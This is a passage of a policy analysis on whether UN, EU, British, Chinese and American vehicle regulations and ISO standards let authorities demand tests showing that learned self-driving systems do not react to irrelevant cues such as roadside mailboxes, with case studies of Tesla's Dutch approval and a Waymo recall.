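An authority can refuse approval to a car that stays put at a green light only if the car has broken a rule. The main international rules for self-driving vehicles are two United Nations texts from June 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). They cover automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task within stated conditions without human supervision. Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's argument that its system is safe than on fixed tests with a pass mark. A test for spurious features could supply evidence for that argument or help an authority check it, but this is an inference from the general wording of the rules.

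### Two treaties and two dates

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted both Regulation 185 and GTR 26, which its working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) had prepared. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognize each other's type approvals. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members include some that do not use type approval, such as the United States.

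The drafters wanted the same technical requirements under both treaties, but the clause numbers differ. For example, paragraph 8.3.3.1 of Regulation 185 appears to correspond to paragraph 6.3.3.1 of GTR 26, judging by an editorial correction from November 2026 listed on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

Regulation 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. According to the treaty notice (United Nations, 2026), the UN notified members of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an earlier date. It reported that the UN expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which would have been late July 2026. The treaty notice is the better source because it starts the legal period. A country that objects,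 or that announces it will not apply the regulation from the date it takes effect, stays outside it. No authority can grant an approval under Regulation 185 in 2026, and nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will apply it.

GTR 26 has no comparable date. WP.29 entered it in the 1998 treaty's Global Registry on 24 June 2026. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve members in favor, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining. The GTR does not bind manufacturers in a country until that country brings it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency, explains that each member should begin that process for all or part of a new GTR. A member that decides it cannot do so must tell WP.29 why in writing.

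### The manufacturer's argument

In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer makes claims about the system, explains why they hold and supplies the evidence. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft GTR. The safety case's overall claim must be that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

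A manufacturer would support that claim with many smaller ones. A hypothetical one is that a mailbox well back from the road changes the car's braking by less than 0.2 m/s². The manufacturer would argue that a competent driver ignores such an object, and would offer as evidence an equivalence test on pairs of runs with and without the mailbox at many places. A reviewer could ask who chose the limit and the places, and whether the car still braked for a pedestrian on the same streets. But a manufacturer that has never looked for shortcuts has no reason to make such a claim, and its safety case could look complete without it.

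The safety management system is the company's set of procedures for keeping the driving system safe from design to the end of its life. By auditing these procedures, an auditor can find out whether engineers look for shortcuts and do so again each time they retrain the network. The audit cannot show whether a particular network has a shortcut, because the same procedures can produce networks that drive differently. Codevilla and colleagues found such differences when they changed only the random seed.

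According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the proposal for GTR 26, the manufacturer must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The rules on simulation are especially detailed because the manufacturer must show that its simulated results are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the United States, called the simulation requirements in section 5.2.1 of a draft of the GTR "extremely prescriptive" and objected that some cover the qualifications of individual staff. Amendments from June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, added paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, which requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

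That paragraph matters for spurious features because a simulator can be credible for one purpose but not another. It may reproduce braking distances well but render mailboxes too crudely for a camera network to recognize. If the documented scope covers only vehicles, pedestrians and road markings, an assessor has good reason to doubt a simulated result about mailboxes.

The draft was much less specific about how good the results had to be. The Alliance complained that the draft gave no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation and might create an open-ended obligation to test. If the Alliance was right, a manufacturer could not have determined from the draft whether to test a mailbox at 9 places or at 299. The Alliance has an interest in predictable and inexpensive requirements, but its complaint is consistent with the co-chair's description of the drafts.

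### Monitoring cars in service

Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report what the rules call critical and significant occurrences. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes this as a feedback loop for regulators. Each vehicle must also have a system that stores safety-relevant data about its automated driving.

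In the draft the Alliance commented on, the thresholds for reporting included an injury that needed medical attention and damage that required a tow truck. The Alliance considered both too broad, because someone who buys a bandage might count as injured. But these thresholds are too high for finding spurious features. A car that slows for mailboxes rarely injures anyone or needs a tow. If it did cause a reportable accident, an investigator would still have to work out from the stored data that the mailbox had played a part.

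Milder warning signs might reveal such a habit earlier. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on how well simple measures of this kind distinguish crashes from normal driving, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers. Each measure's score is the chance that it ranks a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

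The same measures could help quantify the danger of braking for a mailbox, for example by recording how close the car behind came. The scores, which come from human drivers, show that the measures are informative about crashes, but they do not establish the pass mark, which is how small a gap an authority should tolerate.

### How well the car must drive

The Alliance quotes several requirements from the draft by paragraph number. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how relying on spurious features could violate each requirement.

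| Paragraph of the draft GTR | Wording | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | The system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" | The car stays put at a green light because it has been standing still |
| 4.1.2.1 | "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions" | The car brakes hard for a mailbox, and the car behind hits it |
| 4.1.2.6 | The system "shall comply with traffic rules" | The car drives past a stop sign with stickers on it |

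UN News reported that the adopted rules require driving at least as good as a competent human driver's, so they kept the general standard. UN News also mentioned compliance with traffic rules. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, a May 2026 post on the legal blog Inside Global Tech, described the collision requirement as a duty to avoid collisions with "safety-relevant objects".

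The first requirement fits a test for spurious features best, because both compare the car's behavior with what a competent driver would do in the same scene. The requirement covers unnecessary caution as well as danger if authorities read "competent" to include driving on when the road is clear. An authority that thinks the requirement is only about crashes would have less reason to object to a car that waits at a green light.

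The collision requirement has the strictest wording but would be harder to use. When a car brakes for a mailbox and another car runs into it from behind, the driver behind may have followed too closely. The Alliance points to a footnote in the draft on how complex it is to determine what caused a collision. It asked the American authorities to replace absolute duties of this kind with a standard of unreasonable risk. An authority would then have to weigh how often a shortcut makes the car brake for a mailbox and how much harm that does, whereas under the absolute wording a single collision caused by such braking would be a breach, however rarely the braking happened.

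The rules on failures also fit shortcuts poorly. The regulations distinguish ordinary driving, critical situations and system failures. A June amendment to GTR 26 rewrote paragraph 5.3.1.16, under which the manufacturer describes how the system responds to a failure, for instance by switching to a backup. A system that slows the car for a mailbox has not failed in this sense, because its network is doing what it learned to do. A backup computer running the same network would slow the car too, although a backup of a different design might not. The manufacturer therefore has to deal with shortcuts under the requirements for ordinary driving and critical situations.

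The drafters must also decide which objects the car should respond to. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, an organization concerned with the interests of animals, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". GRVA's experts noted that Annex 5 already describes the behavior of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects, and the group left the proposal for a later meeting. The exchange illustrates the difficulty with irrelevant cues. The drafters have to set a boundary between what the car should respond to and what it should ignore, even though almost everyone would agree that it should brake for a horse and ignore a fly.

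### What an authority may check for itself

The type approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, while a designated assessor may do so under GTR 26, depending on the country. According to Sidley's analysis of the draft, regulators judge whether the test methods and evidence are suitable, and may require demonstrations, audits or further tests. The rules also provide for confirmatory tests of the manufacturer's claims.

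Whether a mailbox can appear in these tests will depend on how freely the assessor can choose them. In April 2026, the European Commission submitted an explanation of paragraph 8.3.3.1, which covers the choice of scenarios. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the choice depends on the driving function, the conditions the manufacturer designed it for and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also consider the description of the system, its safety concept and the manufacturer's claims. The tests can take place in simulation, within the limits of the simulation tools.

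Suppose a safety case claims that a car drives through residential streets as a careful human would. An assessor could test the car on the same residential street with and without a mailbox. If the manufacturer objected that no scenario in its safety case involves a mailbox, the assessor would seem to have the better argument, because under the Commission's explanation the claim about residential streets can also guide the choice of tests. If the manufacturer's simulator cannot draw a realistic mailbox, the assessor would have to use a track or a real street.

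SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed clearer powers for assessors in the same month. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, an authority or technical service could identify situations missing from the manufacturer's test evidence and ask for more evidence about them. It could also decide that a tested scenario needs variations, to check that the manufacturer's evidence is representative. A variation that adds or removes one object and changes nothing else is a counterfactual edit, so this wording comes close to describing a paired test.

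However, it was only a proposal to change the text, so it gives an authority no powers. It would also have required the extra evidence to follow "agreed upon protocols". If the protocol named the objects in advance, the manufacturer could train for them, so it would be better to agree only on the method and draw the objects at random.

Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer has to convince one approval authority, and the other countries that apply the regulation normally accept the result. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities in paragraph 17 also apply to an authority that receives another country's approvals. The United Kingdom's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. If that authority does not look for spurious features, a stricter authority elsewhere may accept the car without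 examining it.

### The guidance document

The regulations use general terms, so government and industry experts are writing a Guidance and Interpretation Document. It provides explanations and examples alongside the regulatory text "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority could use the document to explain why it wants a particular kind of evidence, but could not refuse approval only because a manufacturer departed from an example.

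GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that GRVA decided in September to submit the document to WP.29's session of 16 to 20 November 2026 as an informal paper rather than for adoption, which could follow in March 2027. Some countries had wanted to finish it sooner, while others worried that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. On this schedule, Regulation 185 will take effect about two months before the guidance can be final.

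GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), lists simulation credibility, safety cases and confirmatory tests among the subjects of the May 2026 draft. None of the listed subjects is specific to learned systems, though the advice on test methods could apply to them.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed amendment that treats the competent and careful human driver as a general concept for comparison, whatever technology the car uses. Under the amendment, manufacturers should explain how they determine what such a driver would do and how they apply the answer. They could use different methods or combine several, and no method would be presumed better than the others.

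This choice of method could affect whether a manufacturer notices a shortcut. One manufacturer might compare its cars with competent drivers scene by scene, and would then see that its car reacts to the mailbox, which drivers ignore. Another might compare accidents per million kilometres, which can miss a shortcut for years. The proposed passage would favour neither method, so the assessor would have to argue from the particular safety case that accident rates are not enough.

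### Lane keeping and driver assistance

Two older UN regulations cover systems with a narrower task. One of them, Regulation 157, applies to automated lane keeping, in which the car controls its own speed and steering within its lane. In September 2026, GRVA adopted amendments to it that concern safety management systems, which are one of the main elements of Regulation 185.

Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver stays responsible. Its text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, includes annexes on physical tests and on the credibility of simulation tools. The manufacturer must design the system to follow national traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre by itself. According to the regulation, full compliance may be impossible because the rules vary so much between countries, and the driver's continued involvement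 is meant to make up for this.

The driver's supervision is a weaker safeguard against errors caused by spurious features than against those caused by unfamiliar traffic rules. An attentive driver has time to stop the system when it prepares to make a forbidden turn. But if it brakes suddenly for a mailbox, the driver gets no warning, and the car behind may have to brake before the driver can react.

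Regulation 171 also shows that learned systems are hard to assess with older kinds of test. Slides on CIRCABC, the European Commission's document-sharing site, argue that end-to-end driver assistance systems, in which one large learned model turns sensor data into control commands, may not meet every requirement of the regulation. One reason is that engineers cannot always hold these systems to specific limits in practice. The slides also point to the traditional approach to testing and to limits on repeatability.

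If repeatability is poor, a tester checking for spurious features would have to run each version several times and compare the averages. In a test with a fixed limit, the car might meet the limit in one run and exceed it in another.

### Rules for any technology and concerns about learned systems

Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, a law firm's summary, describes the adopted regulation as technology-neutral and performance-based. Such a rule applies to what the car does, whether engineers wrote its software by hand or trained it on recordings. This suits behavioral testing, because the authority can fail a car for braking at a mailbox without showing that a neural network learned to do so.

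The approach makes it harder for an auditor to find out why the car behaves as it does. If a hand-written program slows down for mailboxes, an engineer can search the code for the instruction and remove it. A learned policy has no such instruction, so the auditor has to find the dependence by experiment, using the kinds of test described earlier. This works only if the auditor thinks of the right cue or searches widely enough.

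In December 2025, while the experts were drafting the GTR, the associations of parts suppliers (CLEPA) and vehicle manufacturers (OICA) submitted a paper entitled "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) links the paper to the draft.

In October 2026, four months after the vote, Japan proposed that the drafting group consider end-to-end systems separately. It saw benefits in these systems, including flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. But it was concerned that people have little insight into how they reach decisions, that their behavior is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan suggested first identifying the main issues, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then considering amendments.

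A test for spurious features would partly address the first concern by showing whether a given cue changes the car's behavior. It would help less with accident investigations, because a general tendency to brake for mailboxes does not prove that a mailbox caused a particular accident.

Japan's proposal is part of a second phase of the UN work, for which WP.29 extended the drafting group's mandate by three years. The proposal suggests that at least one of the governments that led the drafting is not sure the general requirements are enough for end-to-end systems, but it does not mean that the adopted rules exempt those systems.

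### The working group on artificial intelligence

A separate UN group has been trying to help auditors with learned systems, but governments have been slow to agree on what that help should look like. In early 2024, GRVA presented WP.29 with a text on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The text began as a draft resolution, but GRVA renamed it a "guidance document" because it was still immature, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Canada and the European Commission considered the document valuable but saw no need to endorse it yet, since they expected it to change with the technology.

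In March 2025, the United Kingdom and Germany proposed a working group on the subject. In their paper, which GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025) summarizes, they observed that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which artificial intelligence performs safety-critical functions. They wrote that approval authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development ...", and warned that general laws on artificial intelligence might not suit the automotive sector.

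This is the clearest statement in the UN record of the problem that a test for spurious features would address. But the paper was about auditing how manufacturers develop their systems, and a frame of reference for such audits need not include any test of the finished network. An auditor could check that a company had documented its data and followed its procedures without finding out whether the car brakes for mailboxes.

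The United Kingdom and Germany wanted the group to review existing standards and research, write guidance on best practice, report to WP.29 and then consider whether more work was needed. WP.29 agreed to set up the group. The European Union's representative asked that the group's results not prejudge whether countries needed to take further steps, such as drafting binding requirements.

A year later, the group asked WP.29 to revise its mandate. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* (2026) lists the new tasks, which include a collection of use cases, a list of terms and a "reference document" with guiding questions and answers. The reference document replaced the guidance on best practice.

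The difference could matter to an auditor. Guidance on best practice might recommend that a manufacturer test its network with and without objects that should not affect the plan. A guiding question might only be how the manufacturer knows what the network relies on. The question would still be useful, because a manufacturer without an answer would have to explain why. But an auditor who does not already know the research would struggle to tell a good answer from a poor one, and that difficulty led to the group's creation.

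The European Commission's representative questioned whether the revised mandate would still serve the needs of a number of countries, and suggested that the group might just need more time. Canada, France, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States thought a revision was justified because the original one-year plan had been ambitious. Sweden added that in the longer term somebody would have to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess artificial intelligence. WP.29 adopted the revision.

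The group had a working draft of the reference document by June 2026. At a meeting in London that month, members limited the draft's use cases to driving functions, removed two sections (one of them on other use cases), and added risks that arise over a system's life. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that they also heard a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The narrower scope should help with spurious features, because the remaining use cases concern the systems in which a shortcut can change how the car moves.

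The draft was still unfinished when the group reported to WP.29 later in June. The group had also compiled a literature review, a list of terms, the use cases and a set of draft questions, and it asked for an extension to deliver the document by June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026). If Regulation 185 takes effect in January as planned, it will have been in force for more than four months by then, and authorities may have had to assess their first learned driving systems without the document.

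## What do the EU, Britain, China and the United States ask for?

UN rules apply to a car only through national or EU law. None of the laws discussed here specifies a test for spurious features, so an authority that wanted one would have to rely on its general powers. The last column of the table is an inference from those powers.

| Place | Who decides | When | Could the authority demand the test now? |
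|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The approval authority of a member state | Before sale | Yes, as evidence for a general safety requirement |
| Britain | The Vehicle Certification Agency, and the transport secretary for self-driving | Before use | Yes, once the full authorisation scheme is running |
| China | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Before sale | Probably, when it reviews an application |
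| United States | The manufacturer | Before sale, with official checks afterwards | Not before an ordinary sale, but it can run the test itself later |

### The EU's rule for automated vehicles

A manufacturer seeking EU approval applies to the approval authority of a member state of its choice. The main EU rule for vehicles that drive themselves is Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept with track tests, road tests, checks on simulation tools and reporting from vehicles in service. In the recitals, the European Commission says the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" that matter for each use of the vehicle.

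The regulation also requires that the system pose no unreasonable safety risk compared with similar transport services. It suggests a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although the manufacturer may use another measure. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence from driving alone, a manufacturer would need

−ln 0.05 / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours

without a death. Even a car that met the figure could still brake for mailboxes, because most unnecessary braking kills nobody.

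The car must respond appropriately to the objects and events that matter for driving, and this requirement gives an authority better grounds for a paired test. The authority could run one of its scenarios with and without a mailbox. The EU's framework law on vehicle approval, Regulation 2018/858, also gives approval authorities access to a vehicle's software and algorithms, which could support tests inside the network. An authority can refuse a vehicle that meets every listed requirement if it presents a serious risk to safety. But the law sets no limit on extra braking, so the authority would have to explain why a given amount is a serious risk or a breach.

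Few vehicles have been able to use this route. The Dutch infrastructure minister told parliament in May 2026 that the regulation covers only limited series of vehicles for four uses (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Mobiliteitsbeleid*, 2026). A draft on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, gives the limit as 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year.

In March 2026, the European Commission amended the regulation with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The amendment makes large series possible for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself in a prepared facility. ERTICO, a partnership for intelligent transport, describes new technical requirements and validation procedures for such parking. These requirements and procedures do little to address reliance on spurious features on ordinary streets, where a car passes mailboxes, schools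 and billboards.

According to the Dutch letter, UN Regulation 185 is expected to permit more uses from 2027. The letter also states that an automated vehicle must demonstrably behave like a careful and competent driver. RDW, the Dutch approval authority, is working out how to assess this with CBR, the organization that runs Dutch driving tests. An examiner would notice if a car waited at a green light or braked for no visible reason, but could not tell from one drive that a mailbox had caused the braking.

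### What the AI Act would add

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on training data and robustness, but they do not apply directly to driving systems in type-approved vehicles. Article 2(2) exempts AI systems in products covered by certain older laws, including the vehicle regulations, from most of the Act. Articles 107 and 109 amend the two main vehicle regulations so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new detailed rules under them for AI systems that are safety components.

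Article 109 matters more for automated driving because it amends Regulation 2019/2144, the legal basis of the rules on automated vehicles. The duty to take requirements into account leaves the Commission much freedom over what to include. The duty did not yet apply when the Commission adopted the valet parking amendment in March 2026, because these articles took effect in August.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The delay has little direct effect on cars, because the duties apply to cars only if the Commission writes those duties into vehicle law.

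If it does, two articles would be relevant to spurious features. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for gaps and for biases likely to affect health and safety. The data must also suit the places and circumstances in which people will use the system. A manufacturer might then have to check whether mailboxes and schools always occur together in the streets it recorded. This check would show whether the policy could have learned a shortcut, but only a test of the trained policy can show whether it did.

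Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. An authority could argue that a robust car should not change how it drives when a mailbox appears without a school, but the manufacturer could reply that the mailbox is neither an error nor a fault.

The same article deals with feedback loops, where a system's output influences its later input, but only in systems that continue to learn after sale. The copycat problem, in which a car brakes once and then keeps braking because it has just braked, seems similar, but it can occur in a car with a fixed network that learns nothing new, so the clause would not apply.

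### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026, according to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla describes the system as "trained on billions of kilometers of real-world driving data". In its approval statement, RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving. The driver remains responsible and must watch the road, but may take their hands off the steering wheel.

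The approval rests on UN Regulation 171 and Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance. Article 39 lets an authority approve a technology that existing rules do not accommodate, if the manufacturer supplies test results proving at least an equivalent level of safety. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* also reports that RDW cited Article 39.

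The testing that RDW describes was extensive. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. The tests covered busy city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather, and RDW made more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. (Electrek gives 1.6 million kilometres and more than 4,500 track scenarios, but RDW is the better source for its own assessment.)

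RDW went well beyond reading Tesla's documents. It compared data from the test cars with data from recent Teslas without the system, checked how Tesla had collected its data, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis. But comparing two groups of cars can show only whether they differ on average, so it would be unlikely to reveal a specific fault such as braking for mailboxes.

RDW does not report changing one feature of a scene and comparing the car's behavior, or examining the network itself. It may have done either or both without reporting it. Its public explanation is short, and RDW says it cannot always disclose details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

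Article 39 probably allowed RDW to ask for a spurious-feature test. The manufacturer has to prove equivalent safety for something the existing rules do not cover, so the authority needs some freedom to decide what counts as proof. RDW could have asked Tesla to show, for example, that roadside objects do not change the car's braking by more than a set amount.

RDW also monitors the cars in use, and now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. It said that by June 2026 nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". If RDW had learned of every such incident, this would show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once per 8 million kilometres. But this rate is for the car and its driver together. If the car slows for a mailbox and the driver presses the accelerator, there may be no incident to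 report.

Outsiders cannot check what RDW asked for. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that the assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested confidentiality in 2024. Members of the Dutch parliament raised the issue in June 2026 after news reports that Tesla's safety figures were misleading. According to the record of the debate, Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, the minister agreed that the figures were open to question but said RDW had not based its assessment on them. He would not promise to share RDW's studies in full, because they might contain commercial secrets.

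### How other EU countries responded

The Dutch approval is provisional and applies only in the Netherlands until other countries accept it. Popa reports that the first five to accept it ran no tests of their own. Nine had accepted it by 3 November 2026, according to *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) on the enthusiast site Tesla Mag, which quotes RDW. Finland followed a week later, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

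According to Clubic, engineers from UTAC, which tests and approves vehicles in France, are examining two Teslas on the road instead of relying only on the company's data. A country that has not yet accepted the approval could include pairs of runs, one with a mailbox and one without, in such an examination.

Before Germany backed approval across the EU, it got Tesla to agree to limit how far the car may exceed the speed limit. RDW approved that change in November and, according to Tesla Mag, lowered the maximum margin from 50% to 10%. It also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW called the changes minor and said it had checked the car's behaviour afterwards and found no undesirable effect on its driving.

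Germany could ask for a specific speed margin because the margin is a setting. No setting controls a learned tendency to brake for mailboxes, so a country that wanted to limit it would need an agreed test before it could ask Tesla for a test result.

For approval across the EU, at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the population, must vote in favor. The *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organization critical of the system, gives 15 December 2026 as a possible date. ETSC's letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that a positive vote would also oblige the Commission to propose amendments to Regulation 171. The vote could therefore influence what later manufacturers have to prove.

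### Britain

In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency approves vehicle types. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle also needs authorisation from the transport secretary before it can legally count as self-driving. The vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely" and "legally", which the Act defines as driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

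The Act requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles, which partly determines what is acceptable. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer overall.

A paired test suits the first aim, as it does the similar standard in the UN rules. The second aim is less helpful because automated cars may make roads safer overall by reducing drunk-driving crashes, even if they brake for mailboxes.

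Britain's transport secretary can set authorisation requirements by regulation, so requiring a spurious-feature test would not need a new Act. The authority could also treat the result as evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe, without a separate rule. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. Until then, the authority could ask for the test during preparatory work but could not make it a condition of authorisation under the scheme.

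The Act also makes it an offence to give false information relevant to a vehicle's safety, or to withhold such information when the law requires it. Suppose a manufacturer's tests showed that its car ignored blocked lanes unless traffic cones marked them. If the authority had required the company to disclose those tests, leaving them out could be a crime. A company that had never run the tests would have nothing to disclose, so the offence works best alongside a duty to test.

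### China

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which vehicle types manufacturers may sell, and the State Administration for Market Regulation oversees recalls. In December 2025, the ministry gave its first permits for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions to one model from Changan and one from Arcfox. The Changan model may drive itself on certain roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the Arcfox model on certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

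Restricting a car to certain roads makes it easier to search for misleading cues. A tester can record the signs, roadside objects and road layouts on those roads and test variations of them. But a shortcut that is harmless on those roads may cause trouble once the ministry allows the car onto others.

China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance in September 2025 and proposed that it take effect in January 2027. The draft combines prescribed track tests, driving on public roads and a review of the manufacturer's safety processes. It puts more weight than the EU's approach on scenarios that the authority has written in advance.

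China also has a recommended national standard for track tests of automated driving, GB/T 41798. Its scenarios include traffic lights, obstacles in the lane and pedestrians crossing the road. Fixed scenarios are easy to repeat and allow a fair comparison between cars, but a policy can learn to rely on the test equipment, as PlanT 2.0 did with CARLA's traffic cones.

The ministry could add the missing comparison to a mandatory standard by requiring each obstacle test to be run with and without the obstacle's usual markings. Without such a rule, its best opportunity is probably the review of an individual application, when it can ask the manufacturer for further safety evidence. Since 2025, manufacturers have also had to file software updates with the authorities before sending them to cars. Filing is a good time to repeat a test, because an update may contain a retrained network that behaves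 differently.

### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against NHTSA's safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and airbags. A manufacturer can therefore sell a learned driving system in a car that meets these standards without showing NHTSA which features the network relies on.

Once the car is on the market, NHTSA can buy one and run a paired test on it. It can also demand the manufacturer's test results and order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

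A recall can correct a car's behavior even if nobody knows what caused it. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of about 3,000 robotaxis that could drive past stopped school buses. NHTSA did not have to prove which visual features the software had relied on, because passing the buses was already a safety problem. A test for spurious features would instead be used to find reliance on them before it causes a violation or a crash.

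Tesla's system shows the difference between the two legal approaches. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* refers to two federal investigations of the American version in June 2026, one into cars running red lights and the other into a failure to warn drivers. These investigations began after the software was in use, whereas RDW tested the European version before approving it. RDW says the two versions are not comparable, so a fault in one is not evidence of the same fault in the other.

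NHTSA can require a test before sale without writing a new standard only by making it a condition of an exemption. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption to sell a vehicle that does not meet an existing standard, for example because it has no steering wheel. NHTSA could probably require a paired test as a condition if it could show why the test mattered for safety. A car with ordinary controls that meets all the standards needs no exemption, so NHTSA could not impose the test on it this way.

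A test for all automated cars would require a new federal standard. By law, the standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. In 1972, a federal court rejected part of a crash protection standard because the description of the test dummy was not precise enough to produce consistent results. A rule that relied on a panel of drivers to judge whether a car had reacted "too much" to a mailbox would face a similar objection. A limit on extra braking, measured with a specified object at a specified distance, would be easier to defend.

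The United States voted for the UN's GTR 26, but it does not bind American manufacturers unless NHTSA brings it into national law. The regulation relies on safety cases and official audits, which fit poorly with American self-certification.

### Three ISO documents

Three International Organization for Standardization (ISO) documents fill some of the gaps in these laws. ISO 21448:2022 deals with hazards that arise even though no part has broken, a subject known as the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The standard suits spurious features better than the UN rules on system failures do.

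Under ISO 21448, manufacturers should look for triggering conditions, circumstances that can set off hazardous behavior. In the mailbox example, the triggering condition is a mailbox without a school, and the underlying weakness is the policy's dependence on the mailbox. Manufacturers should deal with known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 applies this kind of safety work to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers the development of a learned component, including its data, and calls for an argument that the component is safe enough. An auditor could ask how the manufacturer knows that the component brakes for the right reason and not because of a spurious cue in the data. As with Article 10 of the AI Act, the answer would have to include evidence from the trained network.

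ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems. Other software in the car can correct or worsen a fault in the network, so a manufacturer that follows this document and ISO/PAS 8800 has reason to test both the network and the finished car.

None of the three documents limits how much a mailbox may change a car's braking or specifies how many mailboxes a tester must try. They help a manufacturer organize the search and explain its evidence, but the manufacturer or an authority still has to set the pass mark.

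ISO documents are mandatory only if a law or contract requires them. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, mentions the predecessor of ISO 21448 when it describes what an assessor should know. That can lead an assessor to ask about triggering conditions, but it does not oblige the manufacturer to follow the standard. None of the laws discussed here makes ISO/PAS 8800 or ISO/TS 5083 a general condition for selling a car. A manufacturer can cite them in its safety case, but an authority can still ask for the test results behind the citation.

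## Could a test for spurious features be made a condition of approval?

An authority that asks for a test for spurious features today has to justify the request under its general powers, and the manufacturer can dispute it. Governments could remove doubt about the authority's power to require the test by making it a condition of approval. The fastest way to do this would probably be through guidance and tests that the authority chooses itself, because a fixed test in the UN rules is unlikely to take effect before 2029. Governments and industry associations at the UN have argued about artificial intelligence in general, so applying their arguments to this test is an inference.

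### Four routes

| Route | Legal step | Who runs the test | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
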